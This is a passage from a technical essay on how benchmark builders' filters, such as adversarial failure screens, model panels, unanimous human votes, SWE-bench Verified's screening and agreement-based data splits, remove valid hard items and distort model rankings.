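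The third step depends on how strict the filter is. If the adversary correctly answers every item that tests a skill, a failure screen removes that skill from the test. A builder can avoid this by keeping some easy items of each kind.

Defenders could also question the fifth step by arguing that a test loses little by leaving out simple inferences if every model that can do difficult ones can also do simple ones. Bowman and Dahl point to evidence from 2019 and 2020 that the top systems of the time failed simple tests of the skills on which they scored highly. Current models are much more capable, but the choice of items can still change which one leads. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment by Hansol Lee and colleagues in which models derived from Llama and Qwen were nearly tied on two reasoning benchmarks. When the questions were sorted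 by two features, either family could lead by 6 to 11 points, depending on which questions were used. The experiment did not involve a failure screen, but it shows how a change in coverage can decide a close comparison.

### Saturated tests cannot separate models either

Defenders of filtering can reply that the leading models often do equally well on unfiltered tests. In Phang and colleagues' own results, the five best models scored between 92.6% and 93.1% on the unfiltered SNLI dev split. With 10,000 items, each score has a standard error of about a quarter of a point, so most of these models are practically tied.

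Bowman and Dahl accept that saturation is a serious problem. When the organizers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, asked researchers for new tasks in 2019, they had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already did as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. High scores also make real progress harder to detect. An improvement from 80% to 81% and one from 98% to 98.1% both eliminate 5% of a model's errors, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many items. In the usual formula for two independent samples, the number needed is proportional to

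p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the score and d is the difference to be detected. This gives a factor of only about 12, because scores close to 100% vary less, but that is still expensive.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *BIG-Bench Hard*, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, dropped out of reports on new models once those models scored above 90% on it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each task with a harder one in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* and revised the new tasks until two Google models both scored below 70%. The new tasks separated models clearly. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 54.2%, and the best general-purpose model averaged 23.9%.

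Kazemi and colleagues concede that a fair comparison between the two reference models and others may not be possible. They also give an example of how the choice of reference model shaped the test. They first tried to make a logic task harder with longer expressions, but one of the reference models solved these by writing a line of Python. So they replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." A reference model that didn't use code might have failed the longer expressions, and the builders might then have kept a task that was easy for models that use code.

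However, they revised whole tasks rather than selecting individual items that the models had failed. Items that a reference model solves can therefore stay in the test, which should make the penalty smaller. On a stricter average that gives more weight to a model's worst tasks, the reference model specialized in reasoning scored 20.2%. o3-mini scored 44.8%, and no other model in the comparison exceeded 9.8%.

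Not all benchmarks are saturated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 56 benchmarks and excluded four because they lacked the headroom to rank the models under study reliably. Another four failed a separate check for rankings that depended on how well models followed an output format.

A wider spread of scores also doesn't always mean better separation. According to Li, Fengshuo Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and could not statistically separate any two neighbors. They then rescored the entries on only the problems that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and three neighboring pairs swapped places, but the researchers still could not separate any two neighbors. Deleting items that every model solves widens the gaps between scores without adding information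 about which model is better.

The reply from saturation is therefore a good argument for harder items, but not for choosing them by one model's failures.

### Filters that leave the ranking almost unchanged

Some filters avoid most of the ranking problem. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) used seven leading open models from different organizations. They classed a question as easy only if all seven answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence, and removed all but a random 10% of these questions. They also removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven models could confidently answer from the answer options alone.

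There is a simple reason why removing easy questions in this way should not disturb the order of the seven models. The difference between two models' scores is

(x − y) / N

where x is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, y is the number that only the second gets right, and N is the total. A question that both get right counts toward neither x nor y. Deleting it makes N smaller, which widens the gap but cannot reverse it. A failure screen, by contrast, deletes questions that only one of the models got right, which changes x or y.

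Gupta and colleagues compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering, including many that had not taken part in it. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Benchmark | Questions removed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 69% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 43% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34% | 0.965 |

On MMLU, a tau of 0.978 means only about 1% of model pairs changed order. The filtered version was also harder, with the best model's score falling from 84.1% to 74.3%. But the filter changed the mix of subjects, removing 73% of the questions about high school government and politics and only 4% of those about abstract algebra. The new average therefore gives algebra much more weight than before. A stable ranking of these 29 models does not guarantee a fair result for a future model that is unusually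 good at algebra or bad at politics.

### Spreading the filter over several models

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries so that filtering does not penalize just one model. Many recent benchmarks already use a panel of models and keep an item if at most a set number of them solve it. Li studied how this affects the models on the panel.

Li first proved that a model can never gain from its own vote, provided that the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored. Imagine giving a panel member's seat to an outside model. The change affects only items on which the other members are split exactly at the threshold and the two models disagree. Among these, the member's vote keeps the items it fails and removes the items it solves. If it keeps e extra items and removes l others, the member's score falls by

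[e·s + l·(1 − s)] / n

where s is its score on the test filtered with the outsider in its seat, and n is the size of the test filtered with its own vote. The result can't be negative. For example, if a member would score 40% on 100 items chosen without its vote, and its vote adds five items it fails and removes five it solves, its score falls to 35%.

Whether a filter favors or penalizes the models used for filtering depends on its rule. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language medical safety test, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refuse to answer. Refusing is the desired behavior, so this filter could favor those five families, a risk the paper set out to check.

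Li measured the penalty by applying published filtering rules to stored results, using randomly chosen panels of models. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, members of eight-model panels lost an average of 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 on panels of 96. On MMLU, the average loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Larger panels reduce the loss for each member, as Phang and colleagues hoped. But builders seldom use dozens of models, and the four to six points lost with eight models are more than many of the gaps between competing models.

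The penalty also applied to answers that had not been used for filtering. When a panel of eight models voted on answers to one version of BigCodeBench's prompts and Li scored its members on another version, they still lost 1.24 points. When four of the eight panel members came from one family, other models from that family also lost about 0.66 points compared with a more varied panel. That effect is small, but it casts some doubt on Kazemi and colleagues' expectation that the unfairness will disappear once newer versions of their reference models come out, because the newer versions may make some of the same mistakes.

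### What happened to the ranking on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro used eight models to filter its questions, half of them from the Llama-2 family. Li looked up how 75 models, including five of the filter models, had answered the original MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Those five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than would be expected from similarly accurate models, though Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Yi-6B gained about one. On the finished benchmark, where questions have up to ten options, the filter models' average loss was similar. But about 14% of comparable groups of other models showed a loss at least as large, so the evidence that the finished benchmark penalizes filter models is weak.

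The ranking on the kept questions shows both noise and bias. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 when Li picked the same number of questions at random. Most of the extra changes involved models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random picks. Li chose the 30% cutoff after running the analysis, so this result is less secure than a planned one.

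Li then added 79 models derived from the filter models. This produced 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, and in each the model that fell behind the other came from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain this. When Li compared models derived from Llama-2-7b with unrelated ones, 315 of 770 pairs changed order, compared with 34 to 44 for random questions of similar difficulty with the same mix of correct answer letters. But people also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filtering, and its builders did not record which step removed which question, so some of the effect may come from the review.

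Filtering with a panel doesn't always reorder models this much. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's tasks, partly by requiring that fewer than half of a panel solve them. About 8% of model pairs changed order between the full benchmark and this subset, which is within the range seen when 148 tasks are chosen at random. When comparing two close models on BigCodeBench-Hard, its small size is a bigger concern than its use of a panel.

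Combining adversaries also leaves some of the problems that Phang and colleagues found. All 18 of their adversaries selected items with lower annotator agreement, so they expect a combination to do the same. Using varied adversaries doesn't restore coverage either, because if nearly all of them have mastered a skill, few items that test it will pass the filter.

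## How human checking removes valid hard items

Human checkers remove ill-formed items, but requiring a minimum agreement among annotators also removes some valid hard items. The number of valid items lost depends on how votes are counted and how skilled the checkers are.

### The main checks

The usual check is a majority vote. SNLI's rule is lenient, requiring only three of five annotators to choose the same label. Bowman and colleagues obtained a gold label for 98% of the items they validated, although all five annotators agreed on only 58%. For 6.8% of the items, the majority's label differed from the writer's and became the gold label. This rule corrects writers' mistakes, but when an item is so hard that most annotators get it wrong, it replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

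Requiring a unanimous vote is stricter than requiring a majority. In *ParallelPARC*, a test of analogies between scientific processes, such as a bat's echolocation and a submarine's sonar, Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024) counted a pair as an analogy only if all three annotators said it was one. The annotators gave the same answer for 78.6% of the 828 pairs, so the remaining 177 or so could not count as analogies. Sultan and colleagues note that the answer can depend on how abstractly an annotator views the two processes. The pairs they disagreed on may therefore include many of the less obvious analogies.

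Requiring annotators to agree unanimously would have removed 42% of SNLI's validated items, and probably more neutral items than contradictions. Annotators agreed less on neutral items, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.77 for contradictions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. AFLite had the opposite effect on the mix, raising the proportion of neutral items relative to contradictions.

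Votes are reliable only if the annotators are, so builders also test the annotators. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) describe a typical procedure in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. Workers first took a qualification test of five expert-labeled questions, and 60% passed by answering at least three correctly. Guessing among four answers would give a worker about a 10% chance of passing, so the researchers also planted expert-labeled questions among the real ones, making up a tenth of the total. Workers earned a bonus for answering these correctly, and seven lost the job because their accuracy on them fell below 50%. Planted questions catch workers who stop paying attention, but easy ones give little evidence of whether a worker can judge a hard item.

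Benchmark builders use experts to check questions in specialized subjects. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly. Experts can disagree as much as crowdworkers do. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of the mathematics of wireless communication, experts scored candidate problems from 1 to 5, and a score below 3 counted against including a problem. Pairs of experts agreed on inclusion only 64% of the time. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, since they voted to include 69% of the problems.

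### How a strict vote selects for ease

Suppose each checker gives the right answer with probability 0.95 on an easy item and 0.70 on a hard valid one, and the checkers make their mistakes independently. If a builder requires *n* checkers to be unanimous, an item survives with probability

pⁿ

where p is the chance that one checker is right. With three checkers, this is 0.95³ ≈ 86% for easy items and 0.70³ ≈ 34% for hard valid ones. If half of the pool was hard, only 29% of the surviving items are. Each extra checker multiplies the ratio of hard to easy items by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

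The next table compares this with other rules. It also includes ambiguous items, on which half of all checkers choose the gold label.

| Votes needed for the gold label | Easy items kept | Hard valid items kept | Ambiguous items kept | Hard share of the valid items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 99% | 78% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 84% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 of 3 | 86% | 34% | 13% | 29% |
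| 5 of 5 | 77% | 17% | 3% | 18% |

Requiring a majority vote keeps most of the hard valid items, but also half of the ambiguous ones. Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all of the ambiguous items, but also most of the hard valid ones. A builder who has only votes to judge items by cannot avoid this trade-off.

Real hard items also vary in p. If half have a p of 0.9 and the other half a p of 0.5, requiring unanimity among three checkers keeps 73% of the first half and 13% of the second, so the hardest items are the most likely to be removed.

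More accurate checkers remove fewer valid hard items. If training raised their accuracy to 99% on easy items and 90% on hard ones, a unanimous vote of three would keep 73% of the hard items, and the hard share would fall only from 50% to 43%. A majority vote of the original checkers gives about the same result.

### A controlled comparison of crowdsourcing methods

A study by Nangia and colleagues provides real data on this selection. They randomly assigned workers to four groups, each of which wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions about short passages. The baseline group only wrote questions, while a second group also explained the reasoning behind each one. Workers in the other two groups took a tutorial and wrote questions in three practice rounds, with feedback after each round, and only the better writers continued. In one of these trained groups, experts graded the questions and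 gave the feedback, while in the other, fellow workers did most of this.

Different workers then answered the questions and could mark a question as invalid. The researchers dropped the roughly 5% of questions for which no valid answer won a majority. For about 500 questions per group, they collected ten answers each. They used four of these and the writer's own answer to set the gold label, and the other six to estimate human accuracy. They also tested RoBERTa after training it on a different set of reading questions.

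| Group | Questions | RoBERTa | People | Unanimous questions | RoBERTa on these | People on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 482 | 87.2% | 95.9% | 340 (71%) | 92.1% | 99.1% |
| Explanations | 471 | 86.7% | 95.5% | 307 (65%) | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| Feedback from workers | 472 | 83.5% | 94.8% | 277 (59%) | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| Feedback from experts | 464 | 80.6% | 92.8% | 271 (58%) | 85.4% | 99.3% |

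Requiring unanimity would remove 29% of the baseline questions but 42% of those from the expert-trained group. The removed questions were also harder for RoBERTa, which had no part in the vote. The figures in the table imply that it correctly answered about 75% of the removed baseline questions and 92% of those that stayed. But RoBERTa would also do badly on ambiguous questions, so its scores cannot show how many of the removed questions were both hard and valid.

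Nangia and colleagues recommend comparing models with people on high-agreement questions, where few labels are in doubt. When they kept only the unanimous questions from the expert-trained group, the gap between people and RoBERTa grew from 12.2 to 13.9 points, and the gap for a stronger model, UnifiedQA, grew from 3.0 to 6.7. In the baseline group, the gap shrank for both models. Part of the increase in the expert-trained group may come from the selection itself, because keeping the questions on which people agree is bound to raise human accuracy, just as AFLite was bound to lower RoBERTa's.

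The experiment also shows why high agreement is a poor measure of a benchmark's quality. Agreement was highest for the baseline questions and lowest for those from the expert-trained group, so choosing the method with the highest agreement would have produced the easiest questions.

Training the writers worked better. Even among unanimous questions, those from the expert-trained group were almost 7 points harder for RoBERTa than the baseline ones. They also contained fewer annotation artifacts of one kind. When trained on passages and answer options without the questions, RoBERTa scored 52.0% on the expert-trained group's items and 69.9% on the baseline items. Training the writers raised the cost per question from $1.75 to $3.76, not counting the experts' time.

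Feedback from fellow workers was less effective, probably because they graded questions much less consistently than the experts did. On that group's questions with unanimous agreement, UnifiedQA scored 97.1%, almost as high as people did. Asking for explanations did not make the questions harder either. In a sample of the explanations, nearly half were copies or near-copies of others, such as a statement that the question required good and deep knowledge.

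### Error, ambiguity and difficulty

Checkers may disagree because someone was careless, because the item has more than one reasonable answer, or because it is difficult. The votes on a single item aren't enough to tell these causes apart. If 30% of people overlook a detail in a valid item, five checkers will all agree on the right answer 17% of the time. They will all agree on the more common reading of an ambiguous sentence equally often if 30% of people legitimately read it another way.

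Careless work is the easiest of these problems to detect, because careless workers disagree with other people on many items. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of 500 NLI pairs on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". To screen for careless workers, they first compared each of the 509 workers with everyone else who had rated the same pairs, and discarded the ratings of 14 who were consistently out of line. After further cleaning, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings.

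To find out whether the remaining disagreement was just noise, they fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ratings they had set aside. A single curve is enough if people differ only by random error around one answer. It was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of all pairs the mixture had a substantial second group of ratings. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force. Collecting more votes will not remove a second group like this.

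Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that widely scattered ratings around one answer may indicate a difficult item. Scatter is a useful sign, but not all hard items produce it. A hard item with one tempting wrong answer divides people into those who choose it and those who do not, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether both groups have a good reason for their answer.

Giving people more context does not reliably resolve disagreement either. In another experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain some of the increase. A builder who adds context to an ambiguous item should still check whether it reduces disagreement.

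Spelling out an item's possible meanings is a more direct test for ambiguity. Liu, Wu and colleagues did this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) for AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 NLI items with one or more accepted labels each. One item has the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple." Five of nine workers called this neutral and four called it a contradiction. All nine chose contradiction when the premise stated that they were married to each other, and seven chose neutral when it stated only that both were married.

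Liu and colleagues found that workers' agreement on ambiguous items rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67 once the workers saw each meaning spelled out. The workers also accepted 97% of the intended meanings as possible readings of the original sentence. Most of their disagreement therefore came from ambiguity in the sentences, and individual workers could recognize both readings. But Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for ambiguous sentences, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary benchmark comes from ambiguity.

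Builders can also ask checkers how sure they are. *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests models that evaluate AI agents, had three annotators compare pairs of examples and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Agreement was higher on the 41 pairs where all three were certain than on the other 109. The benchmark's filter, which uses AI judges, raised agreement but did not keep significantly more of the pairs on which annotators felt confident. This suggests that a filter can remove disputed items without favoring easy ones, although with only 150 pairs the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

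Each cause of disagreement calls for a different response. When a checker has been careless, the builder can discard that vote and ask someone else. An ambiguous item may need clearer wording or several accepted answers, and a difficult one needs a more expert checker. Deleting all disputed items removes valid items that a careless checker misjudged, along with many of the hardest valid ones.

Human checking also removes items that test whether a model notices ambiguity, as people do when they ask what someone meant. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote acceptable versions of the possible meanings for only 32% of a sample of AmbiEnt's ambiguous items. A benchmark built only from items with unanimous labels would not have revealed this weakness.

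### How many rejected items are sound

Benchmark builders seldom re-examine the items their quality checks reject, so they rarely find out how many of those items were good. Cho and Lee (2026) did re-examine rejected items in *RARE*, though their checker was a language model. RARE is a method for building tests of search systems that must find facts in large collections of similar documents, such as patents and financial reports. A model extracts facts from the documents and writes questions that combine them.

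One filter removes facts that are incomplete, trivial or not really factual. Another checks each question against five criteria, such as whether it is clear and whether the facts are enough to answer it, and rejects the question if it fails any one. A single mistaken objection is therefore enough to remove a good question.

Eight researchers reviewed 240 decisions by each filter, half of them rejections. They judged only 69 of the 120 rejected facts (57.5%) and 61 of the 120 rejected questions (50.8%) to be faulty. They judged the other 110 rejected items to be sound.

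Cho and Lee accept this loss of valid content because they think keeping logically flawed questions would be worse, as those would directly undermine the evaluation. They note that the filters wrongly passed only 20 items, or 4.2% of all 480. For a benchmark, the error rate among the items that passed is more relevant, and it was 8.3% (20 of 240).

Discarding sound questions is most justifiable when a model can easily write replacements. Losing half of the sound candidates at random would then only require some more computing time. But if the filters wrongly reject complex questions more often than simple ones, writing more candidates won't restore the balance, because the new questions will be filtered with the same bias. To check for this bias, a builder would have to compare the difficulty of the sound questions the filters rejected with that of the sound questions they kept, as well as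 count how many rejected questions were sound and how many were faulty.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues reduced it to 1,000. Early on, they removed duplicates and balanced the topics. When they had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Selecting questions that models get wrong can increase the share of wrong answer keys, so the later label checks were particularly important.

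For these checks, the researchers compared the official answers with the original sources and with answers from models that could search the web. They dropped ambiguous questions and those whose sources disagreed, and corrected some official answers. They tracked the effect with an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with its accuracy on the questions it attempts:

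| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label checks | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicts over names, dates and other non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Drop numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop questions that all leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The label checks raised the score by 4.4 points. Of those, 1.9 came from accepting a range of numbers, which removed no questions, so that part of the increase must come from fairer scoring. For example, the test now accepts any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. This change also shows that a builder can sometimes repair an item instead of deleting it. In principle, the other 2.5 points could mean that the checks removed hard questions along with faulty ones.

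Haas and colleagues then dropped the 73 questions that all the leading models had solved, to leave room for future models to improve. This brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's score back down to 55.6%. If it had answered all 73 correctly, removing them would have lowered its score to about 55.4%, so the decrease is almost exactly what removing correct answers would produce.

This last step drops only questions that every model answered correctly, so it is much milder than a failure screen. Like Gupta and colleagues' filter, it can't reverse the order of the models used to choose the questions, at least when they are ranked by number of correct answers. But the final score depends on how many easy questions the builders chose to drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the original SimpleQA, almost the same as on the new version, although fewer of its errors on the new version should be due to bad answer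 keys.

### What the screening of SWE-bench removed

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task consists of a problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code at the time. The model changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the model has not seen. These tests usually come from the programmers who fixed the original problem, and they may require details missing from the report. One task, for example, requires a warning in the exact words the programmers worked out in a separate discussion.

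OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company screened 1,699 tasks for unclear issue reports and for tests that might reject correct solutions. It hired 93 software developers, and three of them reviewed each task. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was "likely to be overzealous". The company then selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

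The reviewers often disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses their ratings to study automatic checking. All three reviewers objected to the clarity of only 61 tasks, while at least one objected to the clarity of about 650. All three objected to the tests for 321 tasks, and at least one objected to the tests for about 1,040. A single objection may still be correct, since one careful reviewer can notice a flaw that two others miss, but the rule gave mistaken objections the same weight as correct ones.

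The screening also removed longer tasks more often. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks (377 of 1,699) would take an experienced engineer more than an hour if nothing were wrong with the task. Only 45 of these are in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI included as many as it could. The screening therefore kept about 12% of the longer tasks and 37% of the shorter ones. These rates would result if each reviewer independently passed about 49% of the longer tasks and 72% of the shorter ones.

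Some of this difference is legitimate, because tasks with longer fixes are more likely to have real flaws. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the original fix averaged 78 lines for tasks whose tests all three reviewers considered inadequate, and 14 lines for tasks whose tests passed every review. A larger change involves more decisions that the report may not mention but the tests may check. So the benchmark would have shifted toward small fixes even if every removal had been correct.

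OpenAI tested whether the screening had removed impossible tasks or just hard ones. Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If the score had risen only because the new benchmark contained more short tasks, scores within each category of task length would have stayed about the same, as they did on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset designed to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the categories too, most clearly in the two shortest.

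This is good evidence that the change in task length does not explain the whole increase, and it is consistent with reviewers having removed impossible tasks. It does not rule out that they also removed hard but solvable ones. Each category covers a wide range of lengths, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so removing its harder tasks would also raise the scores within it. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because so few remained.

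GPT-4o's scores also allow a rough estimate of how many removed tasks were possible. If it solved 16% of all tasks and 33.2% of those that passed the screening, it must have solved about 8% of the removed ones. If the removed tasks were a mixture of impossible ones and ones as easy as those that stayed, about a quarter of them would have been possible. The share would be higher if the possible ones were harder than those that stayed.

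Losing valid hard items affects what a benchmark measures. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that about 90% of the benchmark's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. They point out that the screening also removed vaguely described problems that someone might have solved with more context. Engineers regularly deal with such problems, so a high score is better evidence that a model can make small, well-defined fixes than that it can do an engineer's job.

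### Why the benchmark lost its value anyway

The strict screening still left many faulty tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The error rate for the whole benchmark was therefore at least 16%, higher than Brand and Denain had estimated.

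Most of these flaws were the kind the original reviewers had been asked to find. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removed 148 of the 660 tasks whose tests had passed all three original reviews, mainly because the tests expected an exact error message that the description did not specify. This is further evidence that three reviewers can miss the same flaw, and that a unanimous vote offers little protection against mistakes reviewers tend to share.

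The February audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, its reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the hidden tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or their original solutions. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass a faulty task that a more capable model fails. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected real improvements in programming ability, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

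Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each task, at first separately from the agents, and identified 249. In one broken task, the description showed one space at the start of a line, but the tests required two.

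OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and the tests had to check only one change. The company now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks for testing models. Nangia and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this approach, since expert training for the writers produced questions that stayed harder even after a unanimous vote.

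## When dev and test sets differ from training data

Checking items by hand is expensive, and the training split is usually by far the largest, so builders often check only the dev and test items. SNLI's builders also checked a small part of the training split. Only 2% of the items they checked failed to get a gold label, so the check hardly changed the mix of items. A stricter vote or a model-based filter can change the mix a great deal.

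Suppose half the items in a pool are easy and half are hard but valid, and a model gets 95% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones right. It scores 82.5% on a random test set. If three checkers must agree on every test item, as in the last section's example, hard items make up only 29% of the test and the model scores 88%. If the builder instead deletes four out of five easy items from the test, the model scores 74%. The model and its training data are the same in all three cases.

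A builder can avoid this by filtering the whole pool first and then assigning the surviving items to splits at random, so that the splits differ only by chance. This is why SWAG's builders re-split their questions in every round, and why Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI's training items along with its dev items. However, someone then has to check the training items too, and less training data remains. Matching splits also don't make the test set representative of the task, because every split lacks whatever the filter removed.

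### The Belfort handwriting study

Tarride, Faine and colleagues (2023), in *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the effect of assigning items to splits based on agreement between annotators. The town archives of Belfort, in France, wanted to make 18,500 pages of council minutes from 1790 to 1946 searchable. To train a model to read them, 87 people transcribed 24,105 lines from a sample of the pages. Two people were meant to transcribe each page, but only 37% of the lines got two transcriptions, largely because people skipped lines that were hard to read.

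Nobody had checked the transcriptions, so the researchers used agreement as a sign of quality. They measured it with the character error rate,

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of characters that one would have to substitute, delete and insert to turn one text into the other, and N is the length of the reference text. They then assigned the lines as follows:

- Test: the two transcriptions are identical (2,830 lines).
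- Dev: they differ, but by less than 5% (2,262 lines).
- Training: everything else (19,013 lines), meaning lines with only one transcription or with two that differ by 5% or more.

About 32% of the lines with two transcriptions therefore went into the test split, 25% into the dev split and 43% into the training split. For comparison, the researchers also divided the lines at random into splits of the same sizes. They trained the same kind of neural network on each version, using only the human transcriptions:

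| How lines were assigned | CER on training lines | CER on dev lines | CER on test lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agreement | 8.74% | 6.05% | 5.57% |
| At random | 5.89% | 10.87% | 10.54% |

A model normally makes fewer mistakes on lines it has trained on than on new ones, as it did with the random split. With the agreement-based split, it made more mistakes on the training lines than on the test lines. The share of words with a mistake also followed this pattern. It was 23.9% on training lines and 19.1% on test lines with the agreement-based split, compared with 17.0% and 28.1% with the random split. Tarride and colleagues conclude that their test lines were easier than their training lines and that the test score overestimated the model's performance.

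The size of the overestimate is uncertain. The random test set includes lines that people transcribed wrongly, so a model loses points for reading them correctly. Noisy labels therefore explain part of the gap between 5.57% and 10.54%, and the true error rate on an ordinary line probably lies between the two. The researchers suggest cross-validation, which averages results over several random splits. That would make the estimate steadier but leave the transcription errors in place. Having experts carefully transcribe a random sample of lines would give a fairer test.

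### Why exact agreement favors short lines

Tarride and colleagues note that perfect agreement favors lines with little text and legible handwriting. The effect of length follows from simple probability. Suppose each transcriber gets each character wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other characters and of the other transcriber. Ignoring cases where both make the same mistake, they agree on a line of *n* characters only if neither makes any, which has probability

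(1 − e)²ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per character, they agree on 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of 20-character lines and 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30% of 60-character lines. If the pool had equal numbers of each, 69% of the lines in the test split would be 20-character lines.

The dev split has a different bias. In a line of 20 characters, a single difference already amounts to 5%, so the line is too different for the dev split. Lines this short can enter only the test or training split. The next table applies the full rule to lines with two transcriptions, for clear handwriting (1% errors) and poor handwriting (3%):

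| Line | Goes to test | Goes to dev | Goes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 characters, clear | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 60 characters, clear | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| 20 characters, poor | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 60 characters, poor | 3% | 27% | 70% |

A short, clear line is about 26 times as likely to reach the test split as a long line in poor handwriting. The dev split, which should stand in for the test split during development, contains mostly longer lines.

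The low character error rate (CER) on the test lines depends more on their legibility than on their length, since people and models tend to struggle with the same handwriting. Length alone would not explain it, because the CER is an average per character. If the model misread 6% of characters in both short and long lines, its CER would be 6% on any mixture of them. Length would matter more for a benchmark that gives credit only when the whole answer is right.

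### Removing disputed lines from the training data

Another way to make the splits more similar is to remove low-agreement lines from the training split as well. Tarride and colleagues tried this with an agreement score that covered all the transcriptions of a line, including two that older models had produced. They formed a consensus text by taking a majority vote on each character and measured how closely the transcriptions matched it. They then trained on the consensus text of the lines that scored above a threshold:

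| Minimum agreement | Training lines | CER on test lines | Words with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,013 | 4.95% | 17.08% |
| 90% | 14,384 | 5.53% | 17.38% |
| 97% | 9,561 | 7.13% | 21.13% |
| 99% | 5,578 | 8.51% | 23.48% |

The paper's running text gives lower character error rates for the two strictest thresholds, but these are the figures in its table of results.

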